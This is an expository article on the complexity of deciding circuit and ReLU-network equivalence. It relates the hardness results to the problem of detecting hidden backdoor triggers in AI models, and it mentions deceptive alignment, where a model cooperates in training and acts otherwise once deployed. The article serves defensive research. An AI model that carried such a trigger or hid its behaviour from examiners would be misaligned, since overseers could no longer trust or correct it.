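# Circuit equivalence, obfuscation and the limits of inspecting a model for hidden triggers

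## Circuits, functions and triggers

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of simple operations that turns input bits into output bits. Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, even if they compute it differently. Whether two circuits are equivalent is a basic question in computer science and chip design. It also matters for AI safety, because a neural network running on a digital computer is a circuit. The network may behave well on almost every input but badly on a rare one, called a trigger. To look for a trigger, someone can try inputs on the network or examine its parts. Complexity theory and cryptography set limits on both methods, but it is harder to say how much those limits matter when screening a real model.

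### Circuits and truth tables

Each operation in a circuit is a gate. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. A NOT gate flips its single input bit. Wires run from the inputs through the gates to the output and never loop back, so one pass through the gates in order computes every value. Circuits are usually measured by size, the number of gates, and depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output (London and Kanade, 2025, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*).

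A truth table lists the output for every possible input. With n input bits it has 2^n rows, and it contains everything there is to know about what the circuit computes, but nothing about how. Take the majority function of three bits x, y and z, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. One circuit for it checks each pair:

(x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z)

Another asks whether x is outvoted, and flips x if so:

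x XOR ((x XOR y) AND (x XOR z))

| x y z | x AND y | x AND z | y AND z | Pair circuit | x XOR y | x XOR z | Flip circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
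| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair circuit has five gates, three AND and two OR. The flip circuit has four, three XOR and one AND. Their outputs agree in all eight rows of the table, but no internal wire in one circuit has the same column of values as any internal wire in the other. The function is the table, and each circuit is one implementation of it. Every function has infinitely many implementations, since inserting two NOT gates in a row never changes a circuit's output, but the two majority circuits show that implementations can differ by much more than such redundant gates.

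Every truth table can be computed by some circuit. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) states that for c input bits and d output bits, a circuit of depth 3 and size at most (2^c + c + 1)d is enough. This bound is 12 gates for the majority function of three bits, but about 3.4 × 10^38 for a function of 128 bits with one output bit, which is far too many to build. The circuits people build are vastly smaller than their tables. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because a circuit can fit in memory even when its table is too large to write out.

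### Neural networks as circuits

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes the results through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the weights. In theory the weights are real numbers, but a computer stores each one in a finite number of bits. In London and Kanade's model, a number has one sign bit and a fixed number of bits on either side of the binary point. The machine rounds after every operation and clamps values that fall out of range. Each addition or multiplication is therefore a function from a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits, so it has a truth table and can be computed by a circuit. Wiring these small circuits together gives a circuit for the whole network.

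*LogicNets* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a single neuron. If the neuron takes X input bits, an engineer can run through all 2^X inputs, record the outputs in a table, and replace the neuron with that table, regardless of how the neuron computes its outputs. With six input bits and one output bit, the table has 64 entries.

London and Kanade show that the circuit stays manageable for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers can be computed by a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves a similar result for precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, using threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their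 inputs are 1.

Networks can also be trained to become circuits of logic gates, as Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the sixteen possible functions of two bits. Afterwards, only the function with the largest weight is kept. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one such circuit reached 99.38% accuracy in 6.48 nanoseconds per image on a programmable chip.

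A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so a language model that accepts texts of different lengths corresponds to a separate circuit for each length. If the model draws its output at random, the random bits count as further inputs. The function at issue is always the one the machine computes, including any rounding. Because the machine rounds after each addition, the order of a sum can change its result, so two programs that implement the same formula may be circuits that are not equivalent.

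### Triggers and access

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a backdoor by way of two functions. The clean function f is the original. The backdoored function f* agrees with f almost everywhere but differs from it on a trigger x*. More exactly, for inputs x from a distribution D and a small number ε,

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

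A trigger is rare relative to a particular distribution of inputs, such as the texts in a training set, but it may become common later. For example, a date that appears nowhere in the training data will one day appear in every newspaper. The definition also does not require that anyone planted the trigger deliberately. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to do otherwise when those signs are absent.

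How much an examiner can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the examiner can only choose inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the examiner has the model's full description, including every gate and wire, or every weight. White-box access includes black-box access, since anyone who has the description can run it. But black-box queries can't recover the description. Eight queries reveal the whole table of a three-bit circuit, but no number of queries will show whether the pair circuit or the flip circuit produced it.

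Definitions of white-box access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes access to weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune, but treats information about how a system was developed as separate, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also includes the training data and training pipeline. The difference matters because a record of how a model was developed may expose a trigger that the weights alone do not. Christiano and colleagues use the narrower definition, giving their defender a complete description of the model but no history of its construction. They suggest that a defender with that history might do better.

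### Three questions about a trigger

An examiner can ask whether a model has a trigger, what the trigger is, and whether a particular input is a trigger. These questions differ a good deal in difficulty and in what the examiner needs to answer them, but discussions of backdoors often conflate them.

Suppose the examiner has both the clean circuit and the suspect one. The examiner can easily check whether a given input is a trigger by running both circuits on it and comparing the outputs. Deciding whether any trigger exists is the equivalence problem, which remains hard even when both circuits are fully visible. Finding a trigger is hardly harder than deciding whether one exists. Given a procedure that always decides correctly whether two circuits differ on some input, the examiner can test whether they still differ when the first input bit is 0. If they do, the examiner fixes that bit at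 0, and otherwise at 1, then moves on to the second bit. If the circuits take a 128-bit input and differ somewhere, 128 such tests find a complete trigger.

In practice, the examiner has no clean circuit to compare outputs with, and one who had it would use it in place of the suspect model. This makes it hard to tell whether a given input is a trigger. Static screening judges a model as a whole, without a particular input, and may flag a model as odd without giving any clue to the trigger. Runtime detection judges whether a given input is a trigger for the model, and may catch one even if nobody had established beforehand that the model had a trigger. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on runtime detection because cryptographers had already shown, under standard assumptions, how a backdoor can escape every efficient form of static screening.

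### Efficient computation, NP and coNP

In these results, a procedure is "efficient" if its running time is at most a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size n of its input. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is efficient because it takes at most about five divisions per decimal digit. This definition is a convention with known defects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges. For example, a procedure that takes n^1000 steps counts as efficient but is useless, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as inefficient but would run quickly on any input of ordinary size.

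A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check. One example is deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. Such an input is the certificate, and checking it takes one run of the circuit. Finding one can be much harder, because a circuit with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs and no known method avoids an exponential search in all cases.

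The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short certificate. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that it is not valid. There is no known type of proof that is comparably short for every valid formula.

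A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true, exactly when its negation is valid, so an efficient method for validity would also give one for unsatisfiability. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a given formula true, is complete for NP. An efficient method for satisfiability would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists and that NP and coNP are different classes, but nobody has proved either.

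An input on which two circuits give different outputs is a short certificate that they are not equivalent. Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is therefore in coNP, and the problem is coNP-complete.

### Why testing is not enough

The obvious way to look for a trigger is to try many inputs. Let the clean and the backdoored function differ on a share e of all inputs, and let the tester know the right answer each time, which is already generous. One random test misses the difference with probability 1 − e. All of m independent tests miss it with probability (1 − e)^m, which for small e is close to exp(−em). To exclude a disagreement of that size with 99% confidence, the tester has to bring this below 1/100, so that

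m ≥ ln(100)/e ≈ 4.6/e.

If e is one in a million, 4.6 million tests without a failure are enough. A computer can run these in an afternoon, but they don't rule out rarer triggers. If the trigger is a single input among 2^128, about 1.6 × 10^39 tests are needed, which would take about 5 × 10^22 years at a billion tests per second.

With only black-box access, accepting lower confidence or choosing inputs cleverly hardly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose that the trigger is equally likely to be any of the 2^128 inputs and that the other outputs give no hint of where it lies. A tester who never repeats an input still has to try 99% of them for 99% confidence, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 tests. Testing random inputs, with repeats allowed, would take less than five times as many. Such a trigger will therefore in practice never turn up in random inputs by accident. It is dangerous because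 someone may know it and supply it, or because the inputs that a model meets in use may differ systematically from those on which its developers tested it.

White-box access seems to make a hidden trigger easier to find. Comparing 128 bits with a stored pattern takes 127 two-input AND gates and at most 128 NOT gates, so a difference that 10^38 tests could miss may sit in fewer than 260 gates. A reader who came across those gates would see at once what they were for. This is the reason for hoping that interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, can screen for hidden triggers. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the structure of the computation. They argue that such a defence might pick out the mechanism that distinguishes training from deployment, since that mechanism would be active on the trigger and idle on most other inputs,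 but they admit that examples are scarce. The hope also depends on the comparison remaining recognisable once it is part of a larger circuit. The two circuits for majority are already a reason for caution, because they have the same truth table but no internal signals in common.

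## The difficulty of deciding whether two circuits compute the same function

Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, calls this well known and notes that many sources trace it to Cook's 1971 paper. The proof reduces equivalence to unsatisfiability and vice versa.

### From equivalence to satisfiability

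Let C1 and C2 be circuits with the same n input bits and one output bit each. Feed the same input x to both and join their outputs with an XOR gate:

M(x) = C1(x) XOR C2(x)

Then M(x) = 1 exactly when C1 and C2 disagree on x. The two circuits are equivalent if and only if M is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. For circuits with several output bits, an XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding bits and OR gates combine the results. Chip designers call M a miter. According to *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), building one is the de facto way to check that an implementation computes the same function as its reference design.

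Lecture slides from TU Graz (2022) compare two small circuits in this way:

A = NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)

B = (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

Circuits A and B both output 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Deleting NOT (a AND b) from A leaves a OR b. The table shows the miter of A and B, then the miter of the damaged circuit and B.

| a b | A | B | A XOR B | a OR b | (a OR b) XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
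| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The miter of A and B is 0 in every row. The miter of the damaged circuit is 1 in the last row, where the damage changes the output.

For larger circuits, where nobody can write out the table, engineers pass the miter to a satisfiability solver. Most solvers require a formula in conjunctive normal form: an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables (literals). The Tseitin encoding produces one by giving every wire its own variable. For an AND gate with inputs u and v and output w, it adds three clauses:

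(NOT w OR u) AND (NOT w OR v) AND (w OR NOT u OR NOT v)

All three hold exactly when w = u AND v. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) writes the test as four groups of clauses: one for each circuit, one for the comparison gates, and a single clause that requires the miter to output 1. The formula's length grows in proportion to the number of gates. Solving it takes exponential time in theory, although Greaves (2008) observes that modern solvers are normally quick.

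### From satisfiability to equivalence

The miter shows that equivalence is no harder than unsatisfiability. It is no easier either. Take any circuit D, and let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, such as x1 AND NOT x1. Then D is equivalent to Z exactly when no input makes D output 1. A method for deciding equivalence would therefore also decide unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete by Cook's theorem. For example, consider

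(x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2).

Each of the four possible inputs makes exactly one clause false: 00 the first, 01 the second, 10 the third and 11 the fourth. The formula therefore always outputs 0, so the circuit is equivalent to Z. Without the last clause, it would output 1 only on the input 11, but it would no longer be equivalent to Z.

Equivalence is itself in coNP, because one differing input proves a "no" answer, so this reduction makes it coNP-complete.

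The problem is easier for some restricted sets of gates, which Böhler, Creignou and colleagues (2012) identified in *Complexity Classifications for Different Equivalence and Audit Problems for Boolean Circuits*. If a circuit with n inputs contains only XOR gates, its output is the XOR of some subset of its inputs, possibly flipped if the circuit also uses the constant 1. Running it on the all-zero input and then on each input with a single 1 reveals that subset, so n + 1 runs of each circuit are enough to decide whether two such circuits are equivalent. A similar method works for circuits with only AND gates or only OR gates.

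But once circuits can contain both AND and OR gates, equivalence is coNP-hard, even if there are no NOT gates. This is surprising because satisfiability is trivial for circuits without NOT gates. Changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, so it is enough to try the all-1s input.

Böhler and colleagues' proof starts from a formula H and the question of whether it is valid. They replace every NOT xi in H with a new input yi, which gives a circuit H′ with no NOT gates. Then they compare P with P AND H′, where

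P = (x1 OR y1) AND (x2 OR y2) AND … AND (xn OR yn).

If H is false under some assignment, setting each yi to the opposite of xi gives P = 1 and H′ = 0, so the two circuits differ. If H is valid, H′ outputs 1 whenever each yi is the opposite of xi. Every other input with P = 1 comes from changing 0s to 1s in one of these inputs, which cannot change the output of H′ to 0, so the circuits are equivalent. Jordan proves that deciding equivalence is also coNP-complete for reversible circuits, another restricted family, in which the output always determines the input.

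### Triggers with a clean circuit in hand

The same construction turns any satisfiability problem into a question about triggers. Let f be a clean circuit with one output bit, let C be any circuit with the same inputs, and define

f* = f XOR C.

Then f* differs from f exactly where C outputs 1, so f* has a trigger if and only if C is satisfiable. Any trigger is also a short certificate that f* has one, since running both circuits on it confirms that their outputs differ. Deciding whether a trigger exists is therefore NP-complete, even for an examiner who has the clean circuit and can see every gate of both circuits.

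A backdoored function also has to agree with the clean one almost everywhere, but C might output 1 on half of all inputs. We can fix this by adding k input bits that f ignores and replacing C with a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when C does and all k new bits are 1. On uniformly random inputs, f and f* then differ with probability at most 2^−k, which is below one in a million for k = 20. A trigger still exists exactly when C is satisfiable, so knowing that any trigger must be rare does not make the problem easier.

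The construction does not hide C. An examiner who saw a separate block of gates attached to the output by an XOR could cut it off without knowing whether it ever outputs 1. Deciding whether the two circuits behave differently is hard, but that does not mean the added block is hard to notice.

### Proving a difference and proving equivalence

Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can confirm that two circuits differ by running both on it, but there may be no similarly easy way to show that two circuits are equivalent, even when they are.

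Some equivalences do have short proofs. The circuits A and B from the TU Graz example are equivalent by a few lines of algebra:

NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)

= (NOT a OR NOT b) AND (a OR b)

= (NOT a AND a) OR (NOT a AND b) OR (NOT b AND a) OR (NOT b AND b)

= (NOT a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b)

The steps use De Morgan's law, then distributivity, and then the fact that NOT a AND a is always false. Jordan points out that a small number of local rules like these generate all equivalences between logical formulas. If every pair of equivalent formulas had a polynomial-length derivation, the derivation would be a short certificate of equivalence, and the problem of deciding equivalence would be in NP. Because that problem is coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, some pairs of equivalent formulas have no polynomial-length derivation. The same argument applies to any other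 kind of proof that an efficient procedure can check.

The same asymmetry appears when satisfiability solvers check circuit equivalence, one of the benchmarks in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). If the miter of two circuits is satisfiable, the solver returns an input on which their outputs differ. If it is unsatisfiable, the solver can produce a log of derived clauses ending in the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. A separate program can check the log, but no polynomial bound on its length is known.

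Another way to test whether two circuits are equivalent would be to rewrite each into a normal form that depends only on its function, then check whether the normal forms are identical. Jordan notes that no procedure can do this rewriting in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

### When at most one input differs

A backdoor may have only one trigger. Suppose the examiner is promised that f and f* are either equivalent or differ on exactly one input. This rules out most pairs of circuits, but it doesn't help an examiner who samples inputs. Even with white-box access, the promise doesn't make the problem easy unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Valiant and Vazirani showed this for satisfiability in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986).

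Their reduction adds random constraints to a formula so that exactly one satisfying assignment may remain. Each constraint requires the XOR of a random subset of the variables to equal a random bit, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 1/2. For example, the formula x1 OR x2 has three satisfying assignments, 01, 10 and 11. Adding the constraint x1 XOR x2 = 0 leaves only 11.

Bun (2023), in *Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting*, works out the probability of success. Let S be the number of satisfying assignments, and choose the number of constraints k so that S lies between 2^(k−2) and 2^(k−1). A given satisfying assignment survives all k constraints with probability 2^−k. Two given assignments both survive with probability 2^−2k, because random XOR constraints act independently on any two different assignments. A given assignment therefore survives alone with probability at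 least 2^−k − (S − 1)2^−2k. No two assignments can both be the only survivor, so these probabilities add up:

P(exactly one survives) ≥ S·2^−k·(1 − S·2^−k) ≥ 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Nobody knows S in advance, so the reduction picks k at random from the n values 2, 3, …, n + 1. At least one of them is right, and the overall chance of success is at least 1/(8n).

Suppose someone had an efficient method that worked whenever the promise held. They could run it on many randomly constrained versions of a formula and declare the formula satisfiable if the method ever returned "yes". An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable under any constraints, so the promise holds and the method always returns "no". If the formula is satisfiable, each attempt has at least a 1/(8n) chance of leaving exactly one satisfying assignment, in which case the method must return "yes". If several assignments survive, the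 promise is broken and the method may return either answer, but a "yes" is still correct and a "no" only means another attempt is needed. For n = 128, 4,716 attempts detect a satisfiable formula with 99% confidence.

To apply this to triggers, let C be the circuit for the constrained formula and let f* = f XOR C, as before. Then f and f* differ exactly on the surviving assignments. An efficient method for telling equivalent circuits from circuits that differ on one input would therefore give an efficient randomised method for satisfiability. Valiant and Vazirani related their result to a central question in cryptography, whether NP contains problems whose solutions are unique but hard to find, and saw it as strengthening the belief that such problems exist.

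### ReLU networks

A neural network at fixed precision is a circuit, but a hardness result for general circuits does not automatically apply to small networks of a particular type. Proving hardness for those networks requires a reduction that constructs them. The usual reductions use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

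The most studied problem is reachability, which means deciding whether any input within given limits makes a network produce an output that fits a given description. An examiner needs only a description of the bad behaviour, not a clean network. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, using a reduction from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals in each clause.

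An informal post, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, gives a compact version of the reduction that uses a single hidden layer. It represents true as +1 and false as −1. Because the network accepts any real number as an input, the construction has to make other values useless. For each input x it computes

b(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x − 1).

The first two terms add up to the absolute value of x, and the other two subtract twice the amount by which that absolute value exceeds 1. So b(0) = 0, b(0.5) = 0.5, b(1) = 1 and b(1.5) = 0.5, and b(−x) = b(x). The sum of b over n inputs is therefore at most n, and it reaches n only if every input is +1 or −1.

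Each clause then contributes a penalty. For the clause x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3, the penalty is

ReLU(−x1 − x2 + x3 − 2).

If all three literals are false, then x1 = x2 = −1 and x3 = 1, so the penalty is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If at least one literal is true, the sum before subtracting 2 is at most 1, so the penalty is 0. The network's output F(x) is the sum of the b terms minus all the penalties. It reaches n exactly when the inputs are all +1 or −1 and satisfy every clause.

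The post's example has four variables and four clauses:

(x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3) AND (NOT x1 OR x3 OR x4) AND (x2 OR NOT x3 OR NOT x4) AND (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x4)

| x1, x2, x3, x4 | Sum of b terms | Penalties | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| −1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, and the output reaches 4. The network needs four ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so 20 in total. Its weights and biases are all whole numbers between −2 and 2, and anyone can read off what each ReLU is for. Even so, deciding whether the output of a network of this form can reach n is NP-hard. The problem is also NP-hard for larger models that contain such a layer and whose other parts can pass the values through unchanged.

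Katz and colleagues' original proof needed repairs. They represented truth values as 0 and 1, and tried to keep each input within a small distance ε of one of these by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this does not work. With ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.2 gives 0 and passes the test. Indeed, every x between 0 and 1 passes. They replaced the condition with

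ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = 0,

which holds only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the proof that reachability is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, but an input is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that polynomially many digits would always be enough. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active ReLUs as the certificate. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can efficiently find a suitable input or show that there is none. This also implies that whenever a suitable input exists, there is one of polynomial length.

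The repaired theorem holds even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also for deeper networks in which all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Reachability becomes easy if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because that also bounds the number of activity lists to try. Without any ReLUs, the problem reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes for networks that use only the identity function.

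### Comparing two networks

With one more ReLU, the 3SAT network also shows that equivalence of networks is hard. Let

H(x) = ReLU(F(x) − n + 1).

If the formula is satisfiable, H outputs 1 on any satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, H is 0 everywhere, including at inputs whose coordinates are not all +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate of an input x to the nearer of +1 and −1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false, so the penalty for that clause is 1 at the rounded input. Let d be the total distance by which rounding moved the clause's three variables. At x itself, the sum of the b terms was at most n − d, and the penalty was at least 1 − d. So F(x) was at most n − d − (1 − d) = n − 1, and H(x) = 0. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 is therefore coNP-hard.

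Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, used a similar construction to prove the general result that equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with k hidden layers, for every fixed k ≥ 2. They also explain why a reduction has to handle inputs between the two truth values. If the truth values are 0 and 1, a natural penalty for a clause is ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals). In the unsatisfiable formula with four clauses over x1 and x2, the literals of every clause add up to 1 at the input (1/2, 1/2), so no clause incurs a penalty and the network responds as if it had received a satisfying assignment.

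Stargalla and colleagues gave an efficient equivalence test for networks with one hidden layer. The difference between two such networks is also a network with one hidden layer. Each of its ReLUs bends the function along a flat boundary, and only ReLUs with the same boundary can cancel each other's bends. The test groups the ReLUs by boundary and checks whether the bends in each group cancel. If any bends remain, the two networks compute different functions. Otherwise, their difference is a linear function plus a constant, and the networks are equivalent if it is zero at n + 1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs.

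An examiner can therefore efficiently compare two networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, however, the examiner cannot in general efficiently decide whether such a network's output ever exceeds a threshold, because the threshold acts as another layer. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that for networks with one hidden layer, a thresholded output and inputs of 0s and 1s, deciding whether the output is always 0 is NP-hard even with only three hidden ReLUs. The proof reduces from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. That problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the difficulty here comes from the precision of the weights. The 3SAT network instead has many ReLUs and tiny weights.

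The problem remains hard even if small differences between the networks are allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks differ by at least ε on some input in a given set. Deciding whether they differ by less than ε on every input in the set is therefore coNP-complete.

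If P and NP differ, these theorems rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but not one that is only slightly slower. Stargalla and colleagues close most of that gap under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in 2^o(n) time whether a network with two hidden layers and n inputs has more than one linear piece. Their proof uses networks that output zero on every input exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, so the same bound applies to deciding whether two networks are equivalent.

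Equivalence is easy to decide for a large class of networks with two hidden layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for networks whose architecture meets a "bottleneck" condition and whose weights are generic, which roughly means free of exceptional coincidences. The problem becomes coNP-hard if either condition is dropped. The hardness proof for networks that don't meet the bottleneck condition uses specially constructed weights, so it does not strictly cover generic ones. But generic weights exist arbitrarily close to any given weights, and the paper presents this as strong evidence that the problem remains hard for these wider networks even when their weights are generic.

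## Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

Chip designers check the equivalence of large circuits every day. A chip begins as a description of what should happen in each clock cycle. One program turns this description into gates, others rework the gates for speed and size, and engineers often make manual changes at the end. Any of these steps can introduce a mistake, so designers check the final circuit against the original description. They get an answer for circuits with hundreds of input bits, although circuit equivalence is coNP-complete.

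This does not contradict the theorem, which only rules out an efficient method that works for every pair of circuits. So coNP-completeness alone cannot show that a trigger is hard to find. Examining how the designers' methods work and where they fail helps identify what would.

### How designers check equivalence

An early method uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. Merging identical parts and dropping any test whose two branches lead to the same place keeps it small. For a given order of the inputs, the resulting diagram depends only on the function. For example, the majority function of x, y and z outputs y AND z if x is 0, and y OR z if x is 1. Both branches test y next, and each then either ends or goes on to the same test of z, so the diagram has four tests. The pair circuit and the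 flip circuit both produce this diagram.

A BDD is therefore a normal form, and no procedure can compute one in polynomial time for every circuit unless P = NP. In practice the difficulty appears as size. Consider

(a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR … OR (an AND bn).

If a binary decision diagram (BDD) tests each a together with its b, it has 2n tests. If it tests all the a's first, it has to store all their values, which takes 2^(n+1) − 2 tests. For n = 20, that is 40 tests against 2,097,150. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BDDs prevailed until about 2000 but ran out of memory on large arithmetic circuits, and that satisfiability solvers gradually replaced them.

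A solver works on the miter without writing out the whole function. It sets one variable, then fills in every value that the clauses force. For example, setting the output of an AND gate to 1 forces both of its inputs to 1. If the forced values contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids this combination, and returns to an earlier choice. One such clause can exclude an enormous number of assignments. According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, modern solvers can handle formulas from real problems with millions of variables and clauses, but random formulas remain very hard.

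Even so, the miter of two large circuits is often too hard for a solver to handle all at once. Current tools therefore look for points inside the two circuits that carry the same signal, a method known as sweeping. The tool first runs random inputs through both circuits and records the value at every gate. Two gates that ever differ are not equivalent, while two that match on every random input become a candidate pair. Starting near the inputs, the tool then uses a solver to try to prove that the gates in each pair match on every possible input. After each proof it merges the two gates into one, which makes later proofs easier and may leave very little to prove at the outputs.

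### What the tools can and cannot check

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested their own sweeping tool on 50 pairs of equivalent circuits from industrial arithmetic designs. Each pair's combined circuit had between 18 and 24,773 gates. With an hour for each pair, the tool proved 45 of them equivalent. The standard open-source tool, ABC, proved 25, a solver without sweeping proved 26, and BDDs alone proved 23. The largest pair the new tool solved had 15,604 gates, while ABC failed on one with 2,647.

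Size is a poor guide to difficulty. In one of these designs, the solver proved a candidate pair with 4,280 gates and 96 input bits in less than a hundredth of a second, but could not finish another with 950 gates and 28 input bits in an hour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to long chains of XOR gates, for which the solver's proofs can grow exponentially. When their tool finds many such chains, it switches to a method that in effect tries every input. This took under three seconds for 28 input bits, but it needs about four minutes for 32 bits and half a day for 40, so it is no help against a 128-bit trigger.

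Multipliers are the classic hard case. In the same paper, solvers failed to prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers always agree. A multiplier forms the products of individual bits, accumulates them into two rows, and adds those rows. Engineers have several designs for each of these three stages, and all of them give the same product.

*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of design matters. It compares one optimised 64-bit multiplier, whose final stage is a Brent–Kung adder, with seven reference multipliers that differ only in the final adder.

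| Final adder of the reference | Time to prove equivalence (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Brent–Kung (same design) | 3.04 |
| Serial prefix | 3.15 |
| Carry-skip | 3.37 |
| Ripple-carry | 3.37 |
| Ladner–Fischer | 33.46 |
| Kogge–Stone | 232.18 |
| Carry look-ahead | 5,083.42 |

Every row has the same function and the same circuit under test. Three of the six mismatched adders added almost no time to the proof, but one made it more than 1,600 times slower. Differences in the accumulation stage were worse, and three of those comparisons timed out.

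### Why resemblance matters

*ReVEAL* avoids this problem by choosing a reference that resembles the circuit under test. A neural network predicts which designs the multiplier was built from, and the tool fetches a reference with the same designs from a library of verified multipliers. It then runs an ordinary equivalence check, using the network's top three predictions for the final adder. This proved 255 of 256 multipliers correct at 64 and 128 bits, within an hour each. The best of three algebraic tools, which compare the circuit with a formula for multiplication instead of a reference circuit, proved 191. The resemblance between the two circuits lets the check succeed even though a 128-bit multiplier has 256 input bits, and therefore a truth table of about 10^77 rows.

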